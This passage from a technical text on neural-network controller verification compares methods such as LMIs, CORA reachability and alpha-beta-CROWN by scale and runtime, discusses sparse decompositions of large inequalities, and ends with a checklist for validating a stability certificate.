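| Relaxed LMI for interval matrices (Zhang and Xu) | States and neurons | 8 states | 0.32 s |
| ReLU constraints with memory (Vahedi Noori and colleagues) | Neurons times filter length | 4 states, 2 neurons | 1.3 s |
| Split LMI (Wang and colleagues) | Width of the last two layers | 5 states, 250,000 neurons | Under 1 hour for one trial gain |
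| Reachable sets with CORA (Sasaki and colleagues) | States, time steps and size of the starting set | 12 states, 192 neurons | 33 s |
| α,β-CROWN with a given V (Junnarkar and colleagues) | States, and how small the margins are | 4 states including the controller's, 8 neurons | 9 min |

Sum-of-squares programs usually grow fastest, but they can be solved for larger sparse or low-degree problems than the worst-case formulas suggest. Korda reports examples with up to 50 states, and networks with several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers.

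Sparsity offers another way to exploit the network's structure, besides the split LMI. In the full LMI, each layer shares nonzero entries only with its neighbours and the plant state. By a theorem on sparse matrices, smaller inequalities, each covering the state and two neighbouring layers, can replace the large one without making the test more conservative. For two states and ten layers of 32 neurons, nine inequalities with 66 rows each replace one with 322 rows, but linking them adds about 4,800 unknowns. For a fixed width, the number of inequalities grows only in proportion to depth.

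These decompositions don't help much with a wide layer or a strongly nonlinear plant with many states. A wide layer still gives a large block, and with such a plant, branch and bound may still have to split the state space along many axes.

### A checklist for a certificate

1. Identify the exact property, the equilibrium and the region. Check whether the region also assumes particular starting values for an observer, a filter or the controller's memory.
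2. Recompute the equilibrium using the deployed weights, including their rounding.
3. Recheck the inequalities in exact or interval arithmetic, and compare the margin with the size of P.
4. Confirm that every assumed range, such as a limit on an angle or a neuron's input, holds throughout the set that trajectories can visit.
5. For a learned V, find out which states the verifier excluded near the equilibrium and whether a local proof covers them.
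6. Compare the model's time step, delay, state measurements and actuator limits with those of the machine.
7. Change the mass, friction and other uncertain parameters within their known limits, and check that the certificate allows for the changes.
8. Simulate the most detailed available model from states near the edge of the region. If a run diverges, either the proof is wrong or the two models differ in a way that matters.
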